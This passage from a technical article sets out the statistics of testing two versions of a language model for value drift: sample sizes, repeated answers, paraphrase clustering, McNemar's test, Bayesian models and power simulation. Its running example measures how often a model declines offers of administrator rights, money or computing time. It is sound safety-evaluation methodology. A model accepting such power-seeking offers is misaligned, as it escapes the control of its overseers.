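Both results can hold for the same model on the same problems. For GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.188 between problems and 0.055 between answers, so with one answer per problem, the problems account for 78% of the variance of its score. An updated version might have the same two variances, with true success rates that correlate with the old ones at 0.95. The two versions' variances between problems would then add up to 0.377, and pairing would remove 95% of that, leaving an ω² of 0.019.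 Pairing would not reduce the answer variances, which add up to 0.109, so the problems would account for only 15% of the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores.

For two versions with equal variances, answers contribute more than items to the error in a difference whenever the correlation between their true rates is above

1 − σ²/(K × Var(*x*)).

With GPT-4.1's figures, the threshold is 0.71 at one answer per problem and 0.94 at five. The correlation between observed scores is a poor guide to whether a pair of versions passes this threshold, because answer noise lowers that correlation. In this example, true rates that correlate at 0.95 would produce single-answer scores that correlate at only about 0.74.

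The same reversal appears in the running case. At average rates of 85% and 80%, with an answer variance of 0.10 for each version, the variances between items are 0.0275 and 0.06. With five answers per item, variation between items accounts for 58% of the variance of the old version's score but only 20% of the variance of the shift. At 20 answers per item, items and answers contribute equally to the error in the shift. With more answers, most of the remaining error comes from the items.

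## Calculating the number of items and answers

Once a pilot has supplied estimates of the shift variance and the two answer variances, an evaluator can calculate how many items the full test needs. Miller derives the formula from the standard error of the estimated shift, which is the square root of a paired difference's variance divided by the number of items, *n*:

standard error = √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/*n*].

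K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item from the old and new versions. The MDE, written δ, is a fixed number of these standard errors:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/*n*].

As before, z_α/2 is 1.96 at the 5% significance level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ².

At these error rates the first factor is 7.85. In the running case, the pilot gave an ω² of 0.01 and answer variances of 0.10 for each version, and the evaluator wants to detect a shift of 0.05, or five points. With five answers per item from each version, the variance of a paired difference is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.05, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.05/0.0025 = 157 items. Other values of K give these results:

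| Answers per item from each version (K) | Items needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 1,320 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 95 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 63 | 2,520 |
| Unlimited | 32 | – |

An evaluator needs at least 32 items, however many answers they collect, because increasing K does not remove ω² from the formula. ω² would be 0.01 if the rate of declining fell by 25 percentage points on a fifth of all items and stayed the same on the rest.

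The formula uses the cut-offs for large samples. Adding two items to the result roughly corrects for this, which matters for a test of 32 items but not for one of 660. The calculation also assumes that the pilot's estimate of ω² is accurate. With the more cautious value of 0.025, the 80% upper limit from the same pilot, ten answers per item would require 142 items instead of 95. Raising the power from 80% to 90% at the original ω² would require 127 items.

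### Choosing between more items and more answers

In the table, one answer per item takes the fewest answers but by far the most items, and somebody has to write and check each item. The best K therefore depends on how much an item costs relative to a pair of answers, one from each version.

Let *c* be the cost of an item measured in pairs of answers. If both versions give K answers per item, the whole test costs *n* × (*c* + K). The formula makes *n* proportional to ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K, so the total cost is proportional to

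(*c* + K) × [ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K] = *c*ω² + (σ²_A + σ²_B) + Kω² + *c*(σ²_A + σ²_B)/K.

The first two terms on the right do not depend on K. The third rises with K and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

K = √[(cost per item / cost per pair of answers) × (σ²_A + σ²_B)/ω²].

If an item costs as much as five pairs of answers, the best K in the running example is √(5 × 0.20/0.01) = 10. The test then needs 95 items at a cost of 15 pairs each, or 1,425 pairs in total. The total would be 1,570 at K = 5 and 1,575 at K = 20, so halving or doubling K adds only about 10%. Collecting one pair of answers per item would raise the total to 3,960.

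The same K also gives the smallest MDE for a fixed budget. With a budget worth 1,000 pairs and ten answers per item, an evaluator can use 66 items, and the MDE is 6 points.

In the running example, one answer per item is the cheapest choice only if an item costs less than a tenth as much as a pair of answers. That can happen when an evaluator already has a large pool of suitable questions, but it is unlikely when experts write the scenarios. If an item costs 50 times as much as a pair of answers, the best K rises to about 32.

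An evaluator who has a fixed number of items can solve the same formula for K instead:

K = (σ²_A + σ²_B)/(*n*δ²/7.85 − ω²).

Detecting the five-point shift takes 22 answers per item from each version with 60 items, 73 with 40 items, and more than 1,000 with 32 items. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of answers per item will be enough, and the evaluator must write more items or accept a larger minimum detectable effect (MDE).

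Miller advises choosing a K large enough that σ²/K is much smaller than the variance between items. This works for estimating one model's score but can mislead in a drift test. At K = 20, answers add only 0.005 to the old version's variance of 0.0275 between items, but the two versions' answers account for half of the variance of the estimated shift. The cheapest design can also leave answer noise large. At K = 10, answers contribute two thirds of the variance, but reducing answer noise further would cost more than adding items.

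K need not be the same for both versions. If the new version reasons before it answers and the old one does not, the new version's answers may cost several times as much. For a given amount spent on answers, the noise is lowest when

K_A/K_B = (σ_A/σ_B) × √(cost of an answer from B / cost of an answer from A).

With equal answer variances and a fourfold difference in price, the evaluator should collect twice as many answers from the cheaper version.

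### Miller's examples, recalculated

Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose scores on each question are probabilities, so the answers add no noise. Each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives ω² as 1/9 and finds that detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller therefore recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions.

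The value of 1/9 in the November 2024 version is a slip. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5 makes their covariance 1/24, as Miller states. Then

ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

Pairing therefore halves the variance of an unpaired comparison, from 1/6 to 1/12, whereas Miller calculates a reduction of one third. With the correct variance, the requirement is 727 questions.

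The second example adds answer noise, with a variance of 1/6 for each model, and fixes the number of questions at 198. According to Miller, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² corrected to 1/12, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so the error slightly understated the benefit of repetition.

Neither version of the 1,000-question rule applies directly to value drift, because Miller's example compares two models whose scores on individual questions are only moderately correlated. Scores from two versions of the same model are usually more strongly correlated. With the variances in the running case, detecting a three-point shift takes 262 items at ten answers each but 1,832 at one answer each, so a recommended number of items is of little use without the number of answers per item.

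### One yes-or-no answer per item

Many evaluators collect one answer per item from each version and label it yes or no. They can plan such a test using only the share of items on which the two versions give different answers.

With one answer each, the paired difference on an item is +1 if only the new version declines, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. Its square is 1 on every item where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the average square equals the share of disagreements, *p*. The variance is that average minus the square of the mean difference, or *p* − δ². Since δ² is usually tiny, it can be dropped:

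MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(*p*/*n*), or *n* ≈ 7.85 × *p*/δ².

This approximation is for McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no data. The test uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. If nothing has changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so a sufficiently uneven split is evidence of a change.

Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, used this approximation to calculate the smallest difference that some completed comparisons could have detected (the MDE). In an audit of models that answer questions about long videos from only a few frames, Lin compared methods of choosing those frames. On 200 questions, an elaborate selection method gave the only correct answer 18 times and evenly spaced frames did so 17 times. The two methods therefore disagreed on 35 questions (17.5%), so the MDE was 2.8 × √(0.175/200), or 8.3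 points. For another selection method, tested on 900 questions, the disagreement rate was 19.7% and the MDE was 4.1 points.

The share of questions on which two methods disagree can affect the MDE as much as the number of questions. Among Lin's comparisons on 200 questions, the calculated MDE ranged from 3.1 to 10.4 points. The lowest figure cannot be right, because the two methods in that comparison disagreed on only five questions, so their scores could not have differed by more than 2.5 points. Even if all five disagreements had gone the same way, McNemar's exact test would have given a p-value of 0.0625. The test requires at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, and the approximation requires many more to be accurate.

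In the running case, *p* is the variance of 0.21 plus δ², or about 21%. The approximation gives 668 items, close to the 660 from Miller's formula. An evaluator would expect the two versions to disagree on about 142 of those items, with only the old version declining on about 88 and only the new version declining on about 54.

Without a pilot, the two overall rates still limit *p*. For rates of 85% and 80%, *p* is at least 5%, the value it would take if every disagreement were a new acceptance. If the two versions' answers were unrelated, *p* would be 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 29%. The number of items needed is then between about 157 and 911. An evaluator who must choose a number should start near the top of that range.

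Most of the 21% disagreement would occur even without the update, because two answers from the same version to the same item would differ with probability 2σ², or 20% on average. Lin's models had no such sampling noise because they always gave their most likely output. In a drift test at an ordinary temperature, an evaluator who collects one answer per item uses most of the sample to average out this noise.

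### Token probabilities and temperature

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then drawing one at random. If an item asks the model to reply with A to decline an offer or B to accept it, the probability of A is the rate at which the model would decline if it answered the item forever. Reading that probability directly removes answer noise, so both σ² terms disappear from the formula:

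*n* = 7.85 × ω²/δ².

The running case would need 32 items, or 34 with the small-sample correction. Sending each of the 34 items once to each version takes 68 requests, compared with the 1,900 answers needed at K = 10.

The evaluator needs access to the probabilities and must add up those of equivalent tokens, such as "A" and "a". The method also fails if the model reasons before answering, because the probability of A then depends on the reasoning, which could differ on a second attempt. Averaging the final probabilities over several attempts would still remove the noise from the last token, but not from the reasoning. A one-letter choice may also measure something different from the free-text replies that users see.

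Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but it changes the shift that the test measures. Temperature controls how much of the probability goes to the likelier tokens. For a choice between two tokens, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. A lower temperature therefore pushes every rate towards 0% or 100%, by an amount that depends on the starting rate.

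In the simplified running case, both model versions decline every offer in one group, while the rate of declining in the other group falls from 70% to 60%. The average shift is five points at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the rates in the second group become 84% and 69%, and the average shift grows to 7.6 points. At temperature zero, both versions always give their more likely answer, which is to decline, so the average shift is zero however many items are used.

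Changing the temperature can also change the average score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 33% and 100% and average 67%, but at temperature zero the average rises to 75%. A drift test should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the model, even if that is zero.

### Adapting the allocation to the answers

All the designs so far give every item the same number of answers. Some items hardly need repeating because the model always answers them the same way, so it seems wasteful to ask about them as often as the others. Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling, gives each item a number of answers proportional to the standard deviation of its answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, set it out for language models. With a budget of B queries, question *i* receives

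*m_i* = B × σ_i/(σ_1 + σ_2 + … + σ_n).

In their formula, σ_i measures how much performance varies between rewordings of a question. A drift test would instead use the standard deviation of the difference between one answer from each model version, √(σ²_A,i + σ²_B,i).

In the simplified two-group case, all the answer noise comes from the second group. Moving every answer there doubles K for those items and halves the average answer noise, from 0.0225 to 0.01125 at an average of ten answers per item. Reallocating answers cannot reduce ω², which is 0.0025 in this case, so the number of items needed to detect a five-point shift falls from 79 to 44.

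The standard deviations aren't known beforehand, so Jo and Wilson's procedure estimates σ_i from a few answers to each item and distributes the remaining queries based on those estimates. If it starts with three answers per item, an item that the model declines 85% of the time will get three declines in 61% of attempts. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it receives no more answers and its score stays at 100%. Items with an acceptance among the first three answers get more answers, which bring their scores closer to the true values. If the first three answers count towards the final score, the average is therefore too high.

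*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which presents a method for deciding which model outputs people should check, adds half a success and half a failure to the first-stage results before calculating the standard deviation. Three declines out of three then count as 3.5 out of 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33 instead of zero. This keeps items from being dropped but doesn't make a small pilot accurate. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that errors in a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than sampling every group equally.

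Neyman allocation has a further weakness when an evaluator bases it on the old version alone. Items that the old version always declines would get the fewest answers, but a new willingness to accept those offers may be the drift that matters. The published methods do not face this problem because they were built for other purposes. For example, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) spreads a limited number of labels across groups of questions to estimate a single model's average score.

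When the budget is too small to ask every question several times, Jo and Wilson recommend using about three rewordings per question and as many questions as possible, because adding questions reduces the variance most. They advise against repeating the same wording. This agrees with the table for the running case, where one answer per item requires the fewest answers in total, but it is poor advice if new items are expensive.

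Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between covering tasks and repeating them. They aim for the narrowest guaranteed confidence interval for one model's score on a fixed grid of tasks and planned runs. If all the runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task gives the exact score. The evaluator cannot know that without repeating some tasks, so the repeats mainly show how precise the score already is.

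They tested this with recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using 880 tasks with five runs each. Their method used 1,100 outputs, one run of every task plus a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, and counted how often the two runs disagreed. Compared with drawing 1,100 runs at random from all five runs of every task, it gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. It did much worse on longer runs. In tests of AI agents with up to two attempts per run, its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 conditions.

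A drift test would probably gain less from this method. The intervals become narrow when repeated runs rarely disagree, but in the running example two answers from the same version disagree 20% of the time. The intervals also support claims only about the listed tasks, not about the value in general.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that uses the results so far to determine how much data to collect. It stops questioning a model on an item, or on a whole task, once the estimated range for the score is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten answers per item, it would have reduced the number of answers by 57% to 97%. The resulting scores differed from those from the full data by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

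These errors are small for a report on one model, but 2.2 points is nearly half the shift in the running example. The default target is a 97% range no more than five points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.15 points. Subtracting two such independent scores gives an MDE of 4.6 points, just small enough to detect a five-point shift. The MDE would be larger if the software stopped because a range had stopped shrinking. The two versions may also stop after answering different items, which would reduce the benefit of pairing. An evaluator could avoid both problems by applying the stopping rule to the paired difference instead of to each version's score.

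Pilditch includes a safeguard for rare events. When a score falls below 1%, the software treats the range as five times wider than it is, so it keeps sampling longer. It has no such safeguard near 100%. Anyone using the software to watch for rare bad behaviour should therefore score that behaviour as 1, not 0.

A rule that stops as soon as a difference becomes significant needs more care, because each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows how to avoid this increase in paired comparisons of yes-or-no decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues changed one detail of a job, loan or university application, such as the applicant's religion, and used McNemar's test to check whether a model's decisions shifted. The effects they found in hiring were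 mostly three to five percentage points, about the size of the shift in the running case.

The researchers began with about 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage, using an O'Brien–Fleming rule to decide when to stop. This rule requires very strong evidence to stop early and less as data accumulate. With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the cumulative chance of a false alarm is less than 0.01% when a quarter of the data is in and about 0.6% at the halfway point. The researchers also abandoned a comparison if, after at least 25 disagreements, it had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. The two rules saved about a third of the model calls.

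Of these adaptive methods, this one is closest to what a drift test needs, because it controls false alarms when testing a paired difference. The evaluator still has to calculate the maximum number of items in advance, and should add a few per cent to compensate for testing before all the items have been used. The method uses fewer items when the true shift is much larger than the one planned for, or when there is hardly any shift.

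## Adjusting for paraphrases and other related questions

The sample-size formula assumes that prompts are independent, but many tests contain related prompts, such as paraphrases of one scenario, translations of one question or several questions about one passage. Answers to related prompts carry overlapping information. If an update makes a model more willing to accept permanent administrator rights, the model will probably accept them more often in most wordings of the offer, so an evaluator who has seen the shift on one wording learns less from the next.

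Prompts whose scores are correlated in this way form a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its data sets, 195 prompt identifiers form 75 clusters. Ignoring the clusters would not change the estimated shift, but it would make the standard error too small and so cause false alarms.

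### The clustered standard error

Miller gives a standard error for paired differences that allows for clusters:

standard error = (1/*n*) × √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (*d*_ic − *d̄*)(*d*_jc − *d̄*)].

Here *n* is the total number of prompts, *d*_ic is the paired difference on prompt *i* in cluster *c*, and *d̄* is the average of all the paired differences. The two inner sums run over every pair of prompts within a cluster, including each prompt paired with itself. The outer sum adds these totals across clusters.

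A prompt paired with itself contributes its squared deviation from the average, and these squares alone would give the ordinary standard error. Two different prompts in the same cluster contribute the product of their deviations, which is positive if both shifted more than average or both shifted less. Prompts in different clusters contribute nothing, because the formula treats clusters as independent.

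Suppose the average shift is −5 points, and three wordings of the administrator-rights offer shift by −20, −15 and −10. Their deviations from the average are −15, −10 and −5. The squared deviations add up to 350, and the products of deviations from different wordings, counting each pair twice, add up to 550, so this item contributes 900 instead of 350. On another item the deviations might be +10, −5 and −5. The squares then add up to 150 and the products to −150, so the item contributes zero, because its average shift equals the overall average.

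If every item has the same number of paraphrases, an evaluator can get almost the same result by averaging the paired differences within each item and computing an ordinary standard error from those averages. The 30-item example at the start used this method. Miller's formula gives a smaller standard error, by 1.5% with 34 items and 11% with five, so averaging is safer for small tests.

Some analysts instead fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between clusters directly. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, the usual version assumes that any two prompts in a cluster are equally correlated, whereas Miller's formula does not. If the two methods clearly disagree, some clusters probably contain much closer paraphrases than others.

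### The design effect

The clustered standard error requires data from the full test. For planning, evaluators use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate compared with the same number of independent prompts. With clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

*m* is the number of prompts per cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ, the intraclass correlation, as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, six paraphrases count as six separate items and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, all six give the same paired difference, so they count as one item and the design effect is 6.

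The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each of *m* paired differences has variance *s*² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is the total of *m* variances of *s*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρ*s*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average, (*s*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

In the running case, the evaluator needs 95 independent prompts, with ten answers per prompt from each version. If the test instead uses six paraphrases per item and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so the test needs about 189 prompts, or 32 items.

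With so few items, the cut-offs should come from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, uses this version of the MDE:

MDE = (t_0.975 + t_0.80) × *s*/√*G*.

*G* is the number of items, *s* is now the standard deviation of the item averages, and both t values have *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running case, a single prompt's paired difference has a variance of 0.03, so *s* is √(0.03 × 2/6) = 0.10, or 10 points. With 34 items, the t values are 2.03 and 0.85 and the MDE is just under 5 points, so the test needs about 34 items, with 204 prompts in total.

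The value of ρ must come from paired differences, not from one version's scores. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.9, which reduces 2,400 answers to the equivalent of 407 when comparing different prompts. The study does not apply this correction when it compares models, because they all answered the same prompts and each prompt's shared effect on their answers cancels out. In the running case, ρ for the old version's scores could be as high as 0.73, and an evaluator who used that figure would plan for 440 prompts instead of 189.

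The number of answers per prompt also affects ρ. In the running case, the variance of 0.03 can be split into 0.006 that all paraphrases of an item share, 0.004 that is specific to a wording, and 0.02 of answer noise. With one answer per prompt, the noise rises to 0.20 and ρ falls to 0.03. With unlimited answers, the noise disappears and ρ rises to 0.6. An evaluator should therefore estimate ρ at the planned number of answers, or estimate the three parts of the variance separately.

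### How far paraphrases can replace items

With ten answers per prompt and the t distribution, the running case needs these numbers:

| Paraphrases per item | Design effect | Items | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 59 | 118 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 46 | 138 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 34 | 204 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 28 | 336 |
| Unlimited | – | 21 | – |

Asking each item in three wordings halves the number of items needed, but even with unlimited wordings a study would still need 21 items. Averaging over paraphrases reduces the wording-specific variation and the answer noise, but not the 0.006 of variation that paraphrases of the same item share.

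Paraphrasing a question is still a better use of answers than repeating it. With six wordings and ten answers to each, every item gets 60 answers from each model version, and the test needs 34 items. If all 60 answers came from one wording, it would need 44. With only ten answers per item, the test needs 85 items if each answer comes from a different wording and 97 if they all come from one. This supports Jo and Wilson's advice to reword a question instead of repeating it.

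However, relying on paraphrases makes the plan more sensitive to errors in the pilot. With one wording per item, planning for the cautious ω² of 0.025 raised the number of items required by about half. With six wordings, it nearly doubles the number, from 34 to 65, if items and wordings keep the same shares of ω².

### Design effects in practice

Miller compared clustered and ordinary ("naive") standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect:

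| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / naive error | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |

Ten translations of a maths problem gave about as much information as three separate problems. In RACE-H, having several questions on the same passage reduces the effective sample size only slightly, partly because each passage has just three or four questions.

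Close variants overlap even more. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. ρ was 0.74 for variants of the same template, but only about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. At a ρ of 0.74, doubling the variants per template from five to ten reduces the noise by only about 2%.

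Qiu also tested whether an evaluator can predict this loss, by estimating ρ on 15 source questions and checking the prediction on others. The design-effect formula predicted that concentrating the test on ten templates would make it 2.8 times as noisy, but the measured figure was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited pool of templates, whereas the 100-template test had used up a large share of a small pool, which made its scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.5. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the pool doesn't need the correction. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 clusters, because predictions from six clusters were often far off, with errors from −38% to +20%.

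All these figures describe one model's scores, so ρ for a shift between two versions will usually be lower. Even a low ρ matters when clusters are large. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a conversation full of earlier yes-or-no verdicts changes a model's next verdict. The 8,387 measured shifts came from only 63 items, or about 133 per item. Although ρ was just 0.066, the design effect was 9.7, so the data were equivalent to about 870 independent observations. Testing more models or conditions on the same items could not have raised that figure above 63/0.066, or about 950.

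Accounting for clustering also made one of Temkit's findings look less certain. On content moderation, which had 21 items, an ordinary test gave a p-value below one in ten million. When Temkit instead resampled whole items, the 95% interval just included zero.

Lamberti's study compared two ways of giving a model review comments on code, using 36 tasks with 13 repeated runs each, or 468 pairs of runs per model. The original power calculation overlooked clustering and treated the pairs as independent. For one outcome ρ was 0.78, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 45 independent ones, and for another outcome ρ reached 0.95. Lamberti acknowledges that this calculation does not apply and bases the conclusions on the 36 tasks. With 36 tasks, the MDE is about half a standard deviation of the task-level differences.

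Questions on the same topic need different treatment if the topics are fixed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, into its 14 subjects and compared nine pairs of similarly ranked models. The median design effect was 1.9, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models was concentrated in a few subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a ρ of 0.036 gives a design effect that large. Adjusting for clustering by subject is appropriate if the 14 subjects are a sample of many possible subjects. If the claim covers only those 14, the evaluator should fix each subject's share of the questions and need not treat subjects as clusters.

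Keeping the same mix of question types in every test can remove a lot of noise. Qiu compared tests drawn from a set of 500 maths problems, which covered 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Scores varied nearly three times as much when each test used 12 combinations chosen at random as when every test had the same mix. A drift test about offers of file access, money and computing time should include all three in fixed proportions, and the analysis should treat only paraphrases of the same scenario as a cluster.

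### What goes wrong with few items

The clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. Resampling whole clusters does not solve the problem. In Qiu's data, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one, since a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ.

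The t distribution corrects most of this error if the item averages are roughly bell-shaped. If they are not, the evaluator can use the sign-flip test that Lamberti chose. If nothing has changed, each item's paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. It needs at least six items to reach significance at the 5% level, just as McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements.

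An accurate test can still have little power. With six tasks, Lamberti could detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The evaluation by Betley and colleagues used eight questions, which gives an MDE of about 1.15 standard deviations of the question averages, or 11.5 points if the standard deviation is 10, as in the running case.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how badly ordinary intervals perform in small tests. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using a bell curve for averages of many independent values. For each type of test, they drew 100 true scores and, for each score, simulated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value.

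With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals missed the true score 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often in smaller tests. Miller's clustered standard error and the ordinary method for paired differences also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Much of the error comes from scores near 0% or 100%. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

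These simulations are harsher than the running case. They use one yes-or-no answer per question, whereas each item average in the running case combines 60 answers from each version. Their clusters are also more strongly correlated, with a ρ of 0.5 at the average setting. When Bowyer and colleagues gave two models the same true score, the ordinary paired interval performed about as well as their preferred method, and it did worse only as the true difference grew. Small samples may therefore distort the estimated size of a real shift more than they raise the false-alarm rate.

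### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. For clustered questions, the method assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around the language model's overall rate. It draws 10,000 combinations of overall rate and spread from the prior, weights each by how well it fits the results, and reports the range of overall rates that holds the middle 95% of the weight. Of the methods they compared for clustered questions, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size.

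However, their clustered model describes only one language model's score, and their paired model assumes independent questions. A drift test with paraphrases needs both clustering and pairing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute that can combine them. The evaluator would model the chance of declining as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each item and wording, an average shift between versions, and each item's deviation from that shift. The model estimates all of these together and uses partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on few answers towards the group average.

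The framework can also handle scores that cluster at the extremes. On most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate.

With few items, the result can depend heavily on the prior. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior under which scores in different domains are expected to vary by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Their thousands of answers outweighed it. If the running case used the same prior for how much the shift varies between items, it would imply a typical variation of 1.3 points, whereas the pilot suggested 10. With 34 items, the prior could pull the estimated variation down and make the interval too narrow.

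Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the evaluator simulates results from the prior alone and judges whether they look plausible. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior is also worthwhile. If the test detects drift under only one of two reasonable priors, the data are too weak to settle whether drift occurred. Bowyer and colleagues found that their intervals generally remained at least as accurate as ordinary ones when the prior was wrong, but they varied only the prior for the overall score, not the one for the spread between clusters.

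### Estimating power by simulation

Formulas are least reliable when a test has few items, clusters of unequal size or scores near 0% or 100%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into a calculation for yes-or-no outcomes is only a rough approximation. Instead, an evaluator can simulate the planned test from pilot data:

1. Draw whole items from the pilot at random, with replacement, until the simulated test has the planned number. Keep all of an item's paraphrases together.
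2. Estimate how often the old version declines on each prompt. Pull estimates from few answers towards the average, because the raw rates already contain answer noise and the simulation will add more.
3. Convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Add the target shift, plus random variation between items and wordings that matches the pilot, and convert the results back to rates for the new version.
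4. Draw the planned number of answers from each version, run the planned test and record whether it detects a shift.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The share of detections is the estimated power, with a standard error of about 0.9 points when the power is near 80%.

Shifting the log-odds keeps every rate between 0% and 100%, whereas subtracting five points from a rate of 3% would give −2%. Suppose the old version declines half the offers 72% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, for an average of 85%. Subtracting 0.41 from the log-odds lowers these rates to 63% and 97%, for an average of 80%. The evaluator adjusts the log-odds shift until the average rate changes by the target amount.

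Running the same simulation with an average shift of zero estimates the false-alarm rate. If the rate is 9% instead of 5%, the planned analysis needs a stricter cut-off or a different test, such as the sign-flip test.

An evaluator can also simulate drift that is more uneven than the pilot suggested. If the five-point average fall came from a 50-point fall on one item in ten, as in the earlier example, the test with 34 items and 204 prompts would detect it only about 35% of the time. In three quarters of samples, four or fewer of the 34 items would be affected, which is usually too few for a significant result. Adding paraphrases would hardly help, because they would only reword the same 34 scenarios.

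## Allowing for prompt formats and AI judges

Adding new scenarios to a test reduces all the errors considered so far, but not the error from the prompt format or the AI judge, because every scenario uses the same format and judge.

A prompt format is the way a test elicits a value. An evaluator could present the administrator-rights offer as a forced choice between accepting and declining, ask the model to rate its willingness to accept from 1 to 7, or make the offer and let the model reply in its own words. Free replies need a judge, a language model that decides whether each reply declines the offer.

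### Format effects that cancel and those that do not

A format effect that is equal for both versions cancels in the paired difference, just as an item's difficulty does. If the forced choice makes both versions decline 10 points more often than the open question does, the old version declines 95% of the time and the new one 90%, so the shift is still −5 points. But if the forced choice raises the old version's rate by 10 points and the new version's by 13, the shift in that format is only −2 points. An evaluator who added more forced-choice items would then measure the −2 more precisely but would not detect the −5-point shift on the open question.

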